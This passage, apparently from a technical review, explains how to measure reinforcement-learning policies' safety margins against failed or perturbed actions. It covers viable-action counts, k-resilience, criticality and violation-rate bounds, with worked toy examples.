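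The car that has to pass a post at a distance of at least 0.6 shows the difference between the two measures. Its viable positions, from −1 to −0.6 and from 0.6 to 1, have a total length of 0.8. Λ is therefore 0.8 whichever position the car chooses, but the local margin is 0.4 if it chooses 1 and only 0.05 if it chooses 0.65.

The local margin also shows how large a perturbation the car can withstand. If the car chooses 1, an adversary's action blended in with weight α can shift the car by at most 2α, so the car is certain to miss the post if α is below 0.2.

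This guarantee covers a single step. Over a whole episode, the policy needs a sufficient margin in every state that the perturbations can lead to, and Heim and Spröwitz's condition on landing angles ensures this. A large local margin also does not protect against a failed action, because the replacement action can be any distance from the intended one.

In practice the local margin is rarely known, and Tai does not assume that it is. Calculating it requires knowing which actions fail in the current state, and therefore knowing the viability kernel. The same difficulty arises in robot planning. Steven LaValle (2020) writes in *The region of inevitable collision* that there is no practical way to determine accurately whether a robot in a given state must eventually collide. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* adds that most approximations are either overly conservative or fail to give proper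 guarantees.

Testing shifted actions can only give an upper limit on the margin. If a shifted action leads to a violation, the margin is no larger than the shift. If it does not, the margin could still be smaller than the shift, because a shift of the same size in another direction might cause a violation, and a robot with six motors has many directions to test. Tai's replays of recorded movements can likewise show that an error was large enough to cause failure, but not how large an error would have been harmless.

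### When distance is misleading

Measuring how far an agent is from danger is much easier than counting its viable actions. For slow machines, the two measures often agree, as in the ten-step walk. LaValle notes that at low speeds, the states from which a collision is inevitable are roughly the same as the collision states.

Distance to the drop overstates the danger when there is a railing. If the edge row of the walk has a solid railing, an agent there that moves down bumps into it and stays where it is. The agent is still one step from the drop, but all four actions are now viable. Requiring it to keep two rows away would slow it down without preventing any falls.

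Speed has the opposite effect. In LaValle's simplest example, an object of mass 1 with a maximum braking force of 1 needs a distance of v²/2 to stop from speed v, so doubling the speed quadruples the distance. For a car that can slow down by 8 metres per second every second, the stopping distance is v²/16. At 144 kilometres an hour, or 40 metres per second, this is 100 metres. If the car is 90 metres from a wall on a road too narrow to turn, it already has no viable actions, because even with full braking it will hit the wall at about 45 kilometres an hour. If it starts braking just under 100 metres from the wall, it will brake for almost five seconds before hitting it. A planner that chose ten actions a second would have to look about 50 steps ahead to predict that collision.

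The layout of obstacles, as well as speed, can make a crash unavoidable. LaValle describes a small plane that flies into a cave with a complicated network of corridors. Once it enters, it may be unable to avoid a crash, even if the nearest wall is still some distance away.

In a walking task that Eisele and colleagues use, the robot must keep its body below a certain height. If it jumps too hard, nothing it does in the air can keep it below that limit. The critical action is the push against the ground, which happens while the body is still well below the limit, so a monitor that checks only the height would raise the alarm too late.

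### What the count predicts about failed actions

The count of viable actions is most informative when every action is equally likely to replace the chosen one. Let q(b | s) be the probability that a failure in state s results in action b. The probability that this failure makes a violation unavoidable is then

the sum of q(b | s) over all actions b that are not viable in s.

If all N actions are equally likely, this is 1 − Λ(s)/N. In the edge row, it is 1 − 3/4, or 25 percent. In the ten-step walk, however, a failed action always moves the agent down, which is the only one of the four actions that is not viable, so the true figure is 100 percent.

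The count can also overstate the risk. If a wheeled robot is on a platform so small that driving in any of four directions takes it over the edge, standing still is its only viable action out of five. The formula for equally likely actions then gives a risk of 80 percent per failure. But if the only fault is a lost command, and the robot stands still without a command, the risk is zero.

The share of viable actions also depends on how the actions are listed. If the agent in the edge row had a second action for moving up, the share would rise from three quarters to four fifths, although the drop and the gusts of wind would not change. For continuous actions, the safety measure depends on the units and the range of actions the designer allows.

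Random faults also complicate the definition of viability, because often no state is safe forever if a fault can occur at every step. Eisele and colleagues therefore call a state viable if some policy can avoid violations for T steps with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Suppose that each action in the ten-step walk fails with a probability of 1 percent, and that the agent has plenty of room to move away from the drop. An agent that always tries to move away has about a 1 percent chance of falling if it starts in the edge row, and about a 0.01 percent chance if it starts in the inner row. Both rows are therefore viable if δ is 5 percent, but only the inner row is viable if δ is 0.5 percent.

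Even then, viability only means that *some* policy could avoid a violation, and the policy in use may not be one of them. LaValle mentions a car that cannot reverse and has driven into a dead-end alley. The car can avoid a collision by stopping, but a policy that has never learned to stop will still crash. Similarly, an agent that always chose right would start in the inner row of the walk with four viable actions, as it would under the inner policy. But after one failure it would stay in the edge row for the rest of the walk, and a second failure would make it fall.

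A state with many safe actions can lead to one with few. Massiani and colleagues criticise adding up the counts along a route for this reason, because an action that leads to a state with few options adds as much to the total as a harmless one. A measure that accounted for later states would avoid the problem, but they note that calculating it could require solving another reinforcement learning problem.

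The effect can change which of two states is safer. Suppose that all four actions are viable in state A, but three of them lead to narrow states where only one action in four is viable. The viable action in each narrow state leads back to A, as does A's fourth action. In state B, three of the four actions are viable, and all three lead back to B. If one action fails and a random one replaces it, the probability that a violation becomes unavoidable is 0 in A and 25 percent in B, so A is safer. If this happens twice in a row, the probability is 9/16 (56 percent) in A and 7/16 (44 percent) in B, so B is safer.

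## How many failed actions a policy can absorb

The number of viable actions shows how risky the next failure is, but a run can contain many failures. In the example of states A and B, the state that was safer after one failure was more dangerous after two. A margin for a whole run can instead count how many actions can go wrong before a violation. Some researchers want a count that holds whatever the failures are, while others average over random actions, and the two counts can differ widely for the same policy.

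### The guaranteed count

*Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers* (Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann, 2017) treats control as a game in which a player moves a token between states. Occasionally a failure, such as an actuator malfunction, sends the token somewhere the player didn't choose. The designer lists where failures can lead but not how likely they are, because failures are rare, their frequency is usually unknown, and modelling them realistically would make the game much larger.

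A policy is *k-resilient* from a given state if it wins every run from that state with fewer than k failures. For a safety goal, winning means never entering an unsafe state, so a 1-resilient policy is safe if no action fails, and a 2-resilient policy is safe despite any single failure. The *failure tolerance* of a policy is the largest number of failures it is guaranteed to withstand, which is one less than the highest k for which it is k-resilient. The *resilience* of a state is the highest k that any policy can achieve from there. It is 0 if an unsafe state is unavoidable even without failures.

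In the ten-step walk, one failed action is enough to make the edge policy fall, so it is 1-resilient and has a failure tolerance of 0. The inner policy falls only if two actions in a row fail, so it is 2-resilient and has a failure tolerance of 1. Failure tolerance assumes the worst timing, and the inner policy can survive as many as five failures in ten steps if no two are consecutive.

Other work counts failures differently. *Multi-tier Automated Planning for Adaptive Behavior (Extended Version)* (2020) credits Domshlak (2013) with *k-admissible* plans, which reach their goal despite up to k failures. Yu and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Aineto and others in which "k-resilient" means that the agent may fail up to k times at a state that keeps recurring. A run with many such states could contain far more than k failures.

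### Computing resilience backwards

Neider, Totzke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Optimally Resilient Strategies in Pushdown Safety Games*, describe a simple way to compute resilience when the only goal is to avoid unsafe states. If the agent's actions have certain outcomes when nothing fails, it works as follows:

1. Give the number 0 to all unsafe states and to all states from which the agent cannot avoid them.
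2. Find the states without a number from which a single failure can lead to a numbered state. Give them the next number up.
3. If all of the agent's actions in some remaining state lead to numbered states, give that state the same new number. Repeat this step until no such state is left.
4. Go back to step 2, and stop when it finds no more states.

If the boat above the waterfall drifts whenever an action fails, each position can be numbered by how many failures it takes to make a violation unavoidable. Position 5 is over the falls, and positions 3 and 4 are irrecoverable, so all three get 0. One failure takes the boat from position 2 to position 4, so position 2 gets 1. One failure takes it from position 1 to position 2, so position 1 gets 2. The viable states are those numbered 1 or higher.

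These numbers are for the best possible strategy. For a fixed policy, the calculation is a search for the shortest path to an unsafe state, where each failure adds 1 to the path's length and the policy's own moves add 0. A rower who always rows hard and one who always rows gently both stay in position 1 forever if nothing fails. After one failure, the first rower stays in position 2, while the second slides on to position 3 and over the falls. The failure tolerance from position 1 is therefore 1 for rowing hard and 0 for rowing gently.

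In some states, the agent can stay safe even if every action fails. Neider and colleagues give these states the value ω + 1, where ω stands for infinity. A value of ω means that the agent can cope with any finite number of failures but not with infinitely many. In their example, a father repeatedly asks his daughter Alice to fetch water in a clay jug. If she goes herself, nothing can go wrong (ω + 1). If she sends her brother Bob, their father may get angry, which she can accept unless it happens infinitely often (ω). If she sends her younger brother Charlie, he may break the jug, and a single broken jug is a disaster (1).

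For safety goals, Neider and colleagues' 2019 paper proves that the value ω never occurs if the agent has finitely many actions in each state. A violation happens at a definite moment, after only finitely many failures, so if unlimited failures can cause a violation, some finite number is already enough. An agent can therefore withstand either a fixed number of failures or an unlimited number. The second case is the strict standard mentioned earlier, under which violations are impossible.

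The count can be lower if the agent also has a task. A delivery robot that only has to avoid falling can stay away from a narrow bridge. If it has to keep crossing the bridge to deliver parcels, it can't avoid places where one failed action would make it fall. The 2017 algorithm handles such goals by also giving a low number to states where the agent must either take the risk or fail at its task.

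Two policies with the same failure tolerance can still differ in how easily they fail. The agent that starts the walk in the inner row and always moves right has a failure tolerance of 1, the same as the inner policy. But any two failures make it fall, while the inner policy falls only after two in a row. Neider and colleagues describe a similar pair of strategies with equal resilience. Under one, an undesirable event requires two failures in a row, while under the other a single failure can cause it.

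The agent can detect failures by comparing the state it reached with the one it intended to reach, so it doesn't need a sensor that reports them. It can ignore a failure that makes no difference to the state. But computing the count requires a model of the task and a list of its states, so, like the trimming algorithm, it is difficult when a robot's state consists of many continuous numbers.

### Training an attacker to find the weakest points

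If listing all the states is impractical, a learning program can search for a small set of damaging failures. *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness* (Behzadan and Hsu, 2019) does this for balancing a pole on a cart. At each step, the policy pushes the cart left or right and earns one point. The episode ends if the pole tilts by more than 12 degrees or the cart goes too far to one side, or after 500 steps.

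Behzadan and Hsu trained one policy with each of three common algorithms, DQN, A2C and PPO2, and then trained an attacker against each policy. At every step, the attacker either did nothing or took a one-point penalty to make the policy take the action with the lowest estimated value. They call these "state perturbations" because they have in mind an attacker who falsifies the policy's observations. But they assume that the deception always produces the action the attacker wants. In effect, the attacker replaces actions, so the results measure resistance to failed actions, not to false observations.

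They measure resilience as the fewest replacements that cause the largest possible loss of return, and robustness as the largest loss that a limited number of replacements, here five, can cause. The first two columns of numbers below are averages from tests after training, and the last is from the attacker's training.

| Policy | Replaced actions | Points lost | Points lost with a budget of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
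| DQN | 6.95 | 491.15 | 462.5 |
| PPO2 | 7.72 | 490.47 | 268.2 |
| A2C | 8.71 | 488.16 | 224 |

Both measures rank A2C first, PPO2 second and DQN last. This is weak evidence about the algorithms themselves, because there is only one policy for each, and the DQN policy was trained for 100,000 steps, the A2C policy for 500,000 and the PPO2 policy for a million.

The counts in the first column also do not measure how many failures it takes to make the pole fall. To maximize the loss, an attacker has to end the episode as early as possible. If the DQN policy would otherwise have scored 500, a loss of 491 means the episode lasted only about nine steps, and the attacker replaced seven of the nine actions. A fall at step 400 would be just as much a violation but would reduce the score by only 100 points. The need to end the episode early probably also explains why the attackers attacked mostly in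 the first few steps, which Behzadan and Hsu found noteworthy because earlier work had assumed that attacks near the end would be the most effective.

No episode lost more than 492 points, so if A2C's loss of 224 with five replacements is an average over episodes, at least 46 percent of those episodes ended early. The same calculation gives at least 55 percent for PPO2 and 94 percent for DQN. Five well-timed failures therefore often end an episode early under any of the three policies, and fewer might be enough.

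Behzadan and Hsu describe their result as a lower bound on resilience because a real attacker would not always manage to force the action it wants. But a better attacker might do the same damage with fewer replacements. For actions that fail outright, the count of about seven is therefore an upper limit on the number of replacements needed to do this much damage.

### The average cost of random actions

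Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, replace the attacker with chance. They want to help a person who oversees several drones or self-driving trucks to decide which of them needs attention. Their *true criticality* at time t is the average loss of return if the next n actions are random:

c(t, n) = E[R | the policy chooses every action] − E[R | steps t to t + n − 1 are random].

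R is the sum of discounted rewards from time t onwards. Each random action is chosen uniformly from the available actions, including the one the policy would have chosen. After n steps, the policy takes over again. The *safety margin* for a tolerance ζ is the largest n such that the loss is at most ζ for every number of random actions up to and including n.

If the only reward is 1 for completing the ten-step walk without a fall, true criticality is the increase in the probability of falling. One random action at the start gives the agent a 25 percent chance of falling under the edge policy and no chance under the inner policy. Two random actions cause a fall under the inner policy only if both are "down", which has a probability of 1/16, or about 6 percent. With a tolerance of 5 percent, the safety margin is 0 for the edge policy and 1 for the inner policy, the same as their failure tolerances.

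Grushin and colleagues considered measuring the variance of the return instead, but variance can rank situations wrongly. Suppose a policy's choice earns 100 points and all 20 alternatives earn −100. A random action then lowers the return by about 190 points on average. If the 21 actions instead earn 100, 90, 80 and so on down to −100, a random action lowers the return by only 100 points on average, yet the variance is twice as large. They also rejected always substituting the action that the policy rates worst, which is how Behzadan and Hsu's attacker works, because the policy's rating may be wrong and that action may be harmless.

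Calculating true criticality exactly would mean trying every sequence of random actions. With four actions and n = 32, there are about 18 billion billion sequences. Grushin and colleagues sample them instead, and link the result to a quantity that is fast enough to compute while the agent is running:

1. Run an episode up to time t, save the state of the simulator, and let the policy continue. Record the discounted reward over the next 459 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, later rewards have a weight of less than 1 percent.
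2. Return to the saved state, take n random actions, let the policy continue, and record the reward again. Repeat this at least ten times, until the estimated average loss is accurate to within 0.2 reward units with 95 percent confidence.
3. Record a *proxy* for criticality at the same moment. For a policy that outputs probabilities, this is the difference between the highest and lowest log probability of any action. For a policy that outputs value estimates, it is the difference between the highest and lowest estimate.
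4. Do this at one moment in each of 1,000 episodes, for n = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. Choose half of the moments at random and the other half so that they cover the range of proxy values evenly, because high values are rare.
5. Discard the 5 percent of moments with the highest proxy values, where data are sparse, and smooth the rest. For each proxy value and each n, find the loss that 95 percent of moments do not exceed.
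6. For a chosen tolerance, look up the largest n for which this loss, and the loss for every smaller n tested, is within the tolerance.

The first five steps took about a week of computation on one desktop machine for two Atari games and two agents per game. After that, the running agent only has to compute its proxy value and look up the margin.

The agents, trained with either APE-X or A3C, played Pong, a form of table tennis, and Beamrider, a shooting game. They averaged between 20 and 21 points out of a possible 21 in Pong and played Beamrider at an intermediate level. To check the 95 percent limits, Grushin and colleagues recomputed them from 800 of the moments, leaving out the top 5 percent, and tested them on the other 200. The limits held for 93 to 100 percent of the test moments in every combination of game, agent and n.

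The method worked less well in Pong, where 32 random actions often harmed the APE-X agent less than 16 did. A series of random actions could leave the agent "confused", so that it lost a second point after the random actions had ended, and in some cases this was more likely after 16 than after 32. Testing only powers of two can therefore overestimate the margin. If three random actions exceed the tolerance but two and four do not, the true margin is 2, but the method reports at least 4.

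### Safety margins before a loss in Beamrider

Grushin and colleagues also tested whether margins shrink before the agent's ship is destroyed. They ran 100 episodes of Beamrider and compared the margin one step before the loss with the average over all steps.

| Agent | Tolerance ζ | One step before the loss | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| APE-X | 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| APE-X | 1.0 | 2.00 | 4.72 |
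| A3C | 0.5 | 0.53 | 3.09 |
| A3C | 1.0 | 2.48 | 9.20 |

Judging by the proxy, 47 percent of the A3C agent's losses and 22 percent of APE-X's occurred when the margin was among the lowest 5 percent. A loss counted toward these figures if the proxy value just before it was among the highest 5 percent of all steps. If losses were unrelated to the margin, both figures would be about 5 percent.

Grushin and colleagues conclude that supervising 5 percent of decisions could prevent about half of the A3C agent's losses. Their experiment shows that a supervisor would have been watching when those losses were about to happen, but nobody intervened, so it doesn't show that the losses could have been prevented. One step before a loss, it may already have been too late to save the ship. The supervisor would also face many false alarms, since 5 percent of a 2,000-step episode is 100 steps.

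True criticality measures how much better the policy is than random actions, not how much danger the agent is in. Once a violation is unavoidable, random actions can't make it more likely. If only violations count, criticality is 0 for every n and the safety margin has no limit, even though the guaranteed count gives the same state a resilience of 0. Criticality can be negative if the policy is about to make a fatal mistake that a random action would probably avoid.

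Grushin and colleagues acknowledge that true criticality is low when the agent causes its own destruction, but argue that the proxy usually remains high because the policy has learned from similar situations in which the choice of action mattered. The low margins before losses in Beamrider support this for their two agents. But Karpenahalli Ramakrishna, Mohan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Evolution of Criticality in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that agents can "unlearn" criticality, so that their policies perform well but ignore it when making decisions. A proxy based on such a policy could miss dangerous moments. In their experiments, more exploration during training helped agents retain criticality, presumably because the agents visited critical states more often and tried more actions there.

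A newer measure is based on small errors instead of random actions. *Where Small Mistakes Matter* (2026) studies policies that learn by imitating an expert, and defines the criticality of a state as the worst loss of outcome that a small deviation can cause there, with a fixed limit on the deviation in each component of the action. For the car that has to pass a post, a limit of 0.1 makes the state critical if the expert passes at 0.65, but not if the expert passes at 1. Like the local margin, this measure covers perturbed actions but not failed ones.

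### One fatal action among a hundred harmless ones

Suppose an agent remains in a state with 101 possible actions. One is fatal, the other 100 have no effect, and the policy always chooses a harmless one.

If a failure can result in any action, a single failure can be fatal, so the guaranteed count gives a failure tolerance of 0. An attacker like Behzadan and Hsu's would need one replacement, provided that the policy's value estimates rated the fatal action lowest. The average count is much more generous. The probability that at least one of n random actions is fatal is

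1 − (100/101)ⁿ.

This is 1.0 percent for one action, 4.9 percent for five and 5.8 percent for six. With a tolerance of 5 percent, the safety margin is therefore five actions, or four if one tests only powers of two.

The guaranteed count would still be 0 if fifty of the actions were fatal, although a random action would then cause a violation about half the time. The average count differs between these cases, but, like the count of viable actions, it treats all actions as equally likely. The safety margin is 5 whether a jammed controller always sends the fatal command or the only fault is a lost command that leaves the machine harmlessly standing still. The guaranteed count can differ between these two faults because the designer lists the possible results of a failure. The resilience is 1 with the jammed controller and ω + 1 with the lost commands.

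If a failure can result in any action and both counts are based on safety violations by the same policy, the safety margin is never smaller than the failure tolerance, because a policy that survives every set of k failures also survives k random actions. This no longer holds if the safety margin is based on ordinary rewards. Random actions may greatly delay the agent without causing any danger, which makes the margin small even for a perfectly safe policy.

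A margin based on rewards also depends on the penalty for a violation. With a tolerance of 1 point, the agent can take 22 random actions if the penalty for the fatal action is 5 points, but only 1 if the penalty is 100 points. The probability of a violation is the same in both cases.

A margin of 5 also does not mean that the agent is reasonably safe over a long run, because the margin covers only one series of random actions. If the agent spends 10,000 steps in this state and one action in a hundred is random, the probability of a violation is about 63 percent.

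## Why policies with the same clean record differ once actions fail

In a clean test of the ten-step walk, the edge policy and the inner policy have the same record, although one has a failure tolerance of 0 and the other of 1. Running more clean episodes would not reveal this difference, and the same limit applies to any policy.

In a clean test, an agent visits only the states its policy reaches when every action works, which are often a small part of the states it could be in. Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, compared the states that six trained agents passed through while controlling the same simulated humanoid robot. The agents' states hardly overlapped, even between agents trained with the same algorithm.

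A failed action can move the agent out of its usual states. Whether a violation follows depends on whether the new state is viable and on what the policy does there. Neither affects the result of a clean episode, because the agent never reaches that state.

Two policies can therefore behave identically in every clean episode and differently after a failure. For example, the *straight* policy starts in the inner row, like the inner policy, but always chooses right. In clean episodes, the two policies choose the same actions in the same cells, so no analysis of those episodes could tell them apart.

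The argument also assumes that some actions will fail in use. If they do, the two policies can have different violation rates. Finding out which is safer requires either making actions fail on purpose or calculating the results from an accurate enough model of the task.

### The ten-step walk with failures

Suppose that each action in the walk fails with probability q = 0.025, independently of the others. Under the edge policy, the agent survives only if all ten actions work. The probability of a fall is

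1 − 0.975¹⁰ = 22.4 percent.

Under the straight policy, the agent survives one failed action but falls if two or more fail. This happens in 2.5 percent of ten-step episodes.

Under the inner policy, only two failures in a row cause a fall. Let S(n) be the probability of surviving n more steps from the inner row. Either the next action works, or it fails and the step back up works, so

S(n) = 0.975 · S(n − 1) + 0.025 · 0.975 · S(n − 2),

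with S(0) = S(1) = 1. This gives S(10) = 0.9945, so the agent falls in 0.55 percent of episodes.

| Policy | Falls in clean tests | Falls at q = 0.025 | Average falls in 100 disturbed episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 0 | 22.4% | 22.4 |
| Straight | 0 | 2.5% | 2.5 |
| Inner | 0 | 0.55% | 0.55 |

A hundred disturbed episodes are more than enough to distinguish the edge policy from the inner one, but distinguishing the straight policy from the inner one takes more. How many more depends on how much confidence the tester wants.

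Trained policies with the same clean safety record can also differ in how much action noise they withstand. Massiani and colleagues rewarded an agent for leaning a pendulum towards an angle of 40 degrees, which was too far for its motor to hold. Tipping beyond 90 degrees counted as a violation. They trained without noise, and all the resulting policies leaned the pendulum towards the target but stopped before the point of no return, so all had a clean safety record. The policies that leaned less earned a lower return, but they withstood much more noise when the researchers added it to the actions.

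### How far the violation rate can rise

The clean violation rate does put a limit on the disturbed one. For an episode of H steps in which each action fails with probability q,

rate(q) ≤ rate(0) + 1 − (1 − q)ᴴ.

Suppose the policy runs twice with the same random numbers, once with action failures and once without. The two runs are identical until the first failure, so the run with failures can have a violation that the other lacks only if at least one action fails. The probability of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − q)ᴴ.

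This technique is called a coupling. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), which introduced a method for training policies in small updates, uses it to compare a policy before and after an update. If the two policies disagree on an action with probability at most α per step, they agree for the first t steps with probability at least (1 − α)ᵗ. For action robustness, a failed action takes the place of a disagreement.

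In the ten-step walk, the limit is 22.4 percent, which is exactly the edge policy's rate. A policy with a clean rate of zero can therefore have any disturbed rate from 0 to 22.4 percent, and the limit can't be lowered without knowing more about the policy or the failures.

Sometimes the limit is all a designer needs. If an episode has 1,000 steps and one action in a million fails, failures can add at most 0.1 percentage points to the violation rate. If one action in 40 fails, the limit for the same episode is practically 100 percent, which is too high to be useful. The limit also doesn't help with noise or a weak motor, because these alter every action and the two runs differ from the first step.

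### The slope of the violation curve

A policy's violation curve shows its violation rate at each value of q. The curve's slope at q = 0 shows how quickly the rate rises when failures are rare.

In that case, nearly all episodes with any failure have exactly one. Let h(t) be the amount by which the probability of a violation rises if the action at step t fails and all others work. Then, for small q,

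rate(q) ≈ rate(0) + q · (h(1) + h(2) + … + h(H)).

The slope is the sum in brackets, which is the total harm of single failures. Episodes with two or more failures contribute only terms in q² and higher powers. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* separates the effects of a policy update in the same way, with a main term for the first disagreement and an error term in α² for the rest.

Under the edge policy, a single failure at any of the ten steps is fatal, so the slope is 10. Under the other two policies, no single failure is fatal, so the slope is 0 and their curves start with a term in q². Under the straight policy, failures at any two steps are fatal, and the 45 possible pairs give 45q². Under the inner policy, two failures are fatal only at neighbouring steps, and the nine such pairs give 9q². At q = 0.025, 9q² is 0.56 percent, very close to the exact figure.

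The slope is related to failure tolerance. If a policy never commits a violation without failures and is guaranteed to survive k of them, the lowest power in its curve is at least k + 1. The coefficient of that power reflects how many combinations of failures are fatal, which the tolerance does not measure.

Making failures rarer reduces both policies' violation rates but increases the ratio between them. At q = 0.025, the edge policy falls about 41 times as often as the inner one. At q = 0.001, the edge policy falls in about one episode in 100 and the inner policy in about one in 110,000, a ratio of roughly 1,100. More reliable motors therefore reduce falls by a much larger factor if the policy has a margin.

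A tester can estimate the slope without knowing the real failure rate. The tester makes one action fail per episode, at a random step, and measures how much more often violations occur than in episodes with no failed action. Multiplying this increase by H gives the estimate.

The straight-line estimate is accurate only if an episode rarely contains more than one failure. For the edge policy at q = 0.025, it gives 25 percent, while the correct value is 22.4 percent. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (2025) bounds the error for a policy that follows another policy's choices a fraction α of the time, which is the same mixture as in the probabilistic definition of action robustness. The main term of the bound is proportional to α, but the correction contains α²/(1 − γ)³. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, that expression equals a million times α², so the guarantee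 is informative only when replacements are very rare.

### A limit based on the policy ratio

The coupling argument adds something to the clean violation rate. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, derive a limit that multiplies it. They start with a base policy whose violation probability is at most ε and want to know how safe a modified policy is. If the modified policy is never more than α times as likely as the base policy to choose any action in any state, its violation probability over T steps is at most

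ε · αᵀ.

The proof bounds the probability of each possible episode that ends in a violation. This probability is the product of the probabilities of each action and each resulting state. The modification raises each action's probability by at most a factor of α, so an episode with T actions becomes at most αᵀ times as likely.

This holds only if the starting states and the dynamics stay the same, or if the change in their probabilities has a similar limit. The ratio must also hold in every state, including those the base policy seldom visits. Applying the result also requires a value for ε, which Cloete and colleagues estimated from about 10,000 episodes with the base policy.

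The exponent makes the limit very conservative. In the experiment, a simulated robot had 21 steps to reach a goal without entering a hazard, and running out of time also counted as a violation. With ε = 0.9 percent, the limit reaches 100 percent at α of about 1.25. For α up to that value, the upper estimates from 1,000 test episodes per setting stayed around 2.5 percent.

One can treat a policy with failures as a modified policy. If each failure results in action b, the ratio for b is

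(1 − q) + q / π(b | s),

where π(b | s) is the probability that the original policy chooses b. If it never chooses b, the ratio is infinite and the theorem gives no limit at all. This is what happens in the walk, because the edge policy never moves down. No refinement of the theorem could help, since ε is zero and any finite multiple of zero is zero, whereas the true rate is 22.4 percent.

The theorem is useful for policies that act partly at random. Suppose ε is 0.01 percent, an episode has ten steps, and one action in a hundred fails. If no action is more than 11 times as likely to result from a failure as from the policy's own choice, α is at most 1.1 and the limit is 0.026 percent, while the coupling argument gives 9.6 percent. The theorem's limit is lower because such a policy sometimes chooses the actions that failures produce, so its clean record already includes their consequences.

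Noise is a problem even for random policies. Many robot policies draw their actions from a normal distribution (a bell curve). Adding independent normal noise widens the curve, so the ratio grows without limit for extreme actions. A motor that delivers 90 percent of its torque narrows the curve, so the ratio stays finite. But α is then at least 1.11, which multiplies ε by at least nine over 21 steps.

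### Whether injected failures resemble real ones

Injected failures are informative only if they resemble the failures that occur in use. Hwang and Hong (2023), in *On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning*, raise a similar concern about robust planning. Common methods allow for a jump from the current state to any other state, even though a drone pushed by a gust ends up somewhere nearby. Since these methods prepare for the worst case, a few impossible jumps can dominate the result. Hwang and Hong therefore allow only jumps to states that some action could have reached. A test that replaces actions with other available actions automatically meets this condition.

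The timing of the failures can still be unrealistic. In *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a faulty aileron or rudder sticks at a fixed angle rather than failing independently at each step. Suppose failures in the ten-step walk start half as often, with a probability of 1.25 percent per step, but last for two steps. The share of failed actions is about the same as before. With independent failures, the edge policy fell 41 times as often as the inner policy. Now the edge policy falls in 11.8 percent of episodes and the inner policy in 10.7 percent, because the inner policy's step back up fails as well.

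The choice of disturbance also affects comparisons between trained policies. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 robust training methods and found that methods did not reliably do best under the type of disturbance they were designed for. Among methods that learn by interacting with the environment, for example, one designed for faulty observations also had the highest scores under faulty actions. The rankings depended on the task and the exact disturbance. These scores measure task performance, but there is no reason to expect safety rankings to be more stable.

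A violation rate from a disturbed test applies only to the kind of failure injected, so a tester who expects stuck actuators should inject stuck actuators. This limitation is not a reason to rely on the clean test instead, because that test assumes nothing ever fails.

### What a margin costs

If no action ever fails, a margin brings no benefit and may lower the score. In the cliff game, taking the route one row away from the edge loses two extra points, while a fall loses about 100. If the same were true in the ten-step walk, the inner policy would score better on average once more than about one action in 500 failed. This calculation assumes that points can make up for a fall. If a fall must never happen, the margin may be worth keeping even at a much lower failure rate.

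It is also hard to rule out failed actions. A long record without failures shows only that they are rare, and a policy with a slope of 10 is sensitive even to rare failures.

A policy can also avoid violations by doing nothing useful, like the one-legged robot that learned to stand still. One remedy is to compare only policies that perform the task about equally well when no actions fail, as the edge and inner policies do.

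Staying in one area can also be unsafe. An agent that shuffled left and right in the edge row, making no progress along the drop, would still fall in 22.4 percent of episodes.

Good task performance can also hide poor safety. Chen and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to open a drawer and tested it under conditions outside the training range. Two of the training methods succeeded in 99.6 percent of episodes, but the arm stayed within its limit on joint strain in 84 percent of episodes under one method and in none under the other. With the two policies that had the highest performance scores, a walking humanoid stayed upright for the full 20 seconds in only about a quarter of episodes when its actions arrived 20 to 80 milliseconds late.

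### Violation curves that cross

Which of two policies is safer can depend on the failure rate. Suppose there is a second route along the drop, with a railing beside every cell except the first. An agent on this *railed* route falls exactly when its first action fails, so its violation rate is q.

| Failure probability q | Inner policy | Railed route |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.55% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 8.0% | 10% |
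| 20% | 27.3% | 20% |

The inner policy is safer at the first two rates, and the railed route is safer at the third. Testing only at 20 percent, perhaps to produce many violations quickly, would lead to choosing the wrong policy for a machine whose actions fail 2.5 percent of the time.

Testing at several levels reveals such crossings. *EpiFlow* (2026) tests perturbed actions with deviations of 5, 10 and 20 percent of the largest possible action, and reports safety costs separately from reward. Its policies' safety costs rose only mildly across these levels.

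If two curves cross, neither policy is more robust at every failure rate, and the choice depends on the rate expected in use. When that rate is unknown but low, the slope is a good guide, because of two policies with the same clean violation rate, the one with the smaller slope is safer if failures are rare enough. Here the inner policy has slope 0 and the other has slope 1, and the inner policy is indeed safer at low rates.

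### Thin margin or poor recovery

An agent may fall after a failed action because the failure left it in a state that is viable but unlike any it encountered in training. Such a fall may have little to do with how close the agent was to danger.

Lan and colleagues trained 160 agents on four simulated walking tasks and let each take over in the middle of other agents' successful runs. On the humanoid, agents trained with the common algorithm PPO failed from 81.6 percent of the states that other PPO agents had reached. The agents that had produced those states failed from 3.9 percent of them, so nearly all the states were recoverable. Each agent kept its balance by holding its upper body in a particular posture, and an agent that took over had to change that posture without falling. On a four-legged robot, which is harder to tip over, PPO agents failed from 3.5 percent of other PPO agents'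 states.

Suppose the agent in the ten-step walk starts in the inner row and follows a policy that never learned what to do in the edge row, so it moves down if it ends up there. The agent then falls whenever one of the first nine actions fails, which happens in 20.4 percent of episodes. This is almost as often as under the edge policy, although the agent walks twice as far from the drop.

For someone who has to decide whether to deploy a policy, the cause makes no difference to the violation rate. It does matter for fixing the policy. An agent that gets too close to danger needs a different route, while one that recovers badly needs practice in unfamiliar states. A control test can distinguish the two:

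1. Run the policy in a simulator, make one action fail, and save the state that follows.
2. Let the policy continue without further failures, and record whether a violation occurs.
3. Return to the saved state and let a second policy, which is safe and good at recovering, continue instead.

If only the original policy commits a violation, the state was recoverable and the problem is poor recovery. In the example above, a competent policy would step back up. If both policies commit a violation, the failure probably made it unavoidable, which suggests that the original policy left a thin margin. Under the edge policy, for example, the agent is already falling when the second policy takes over.

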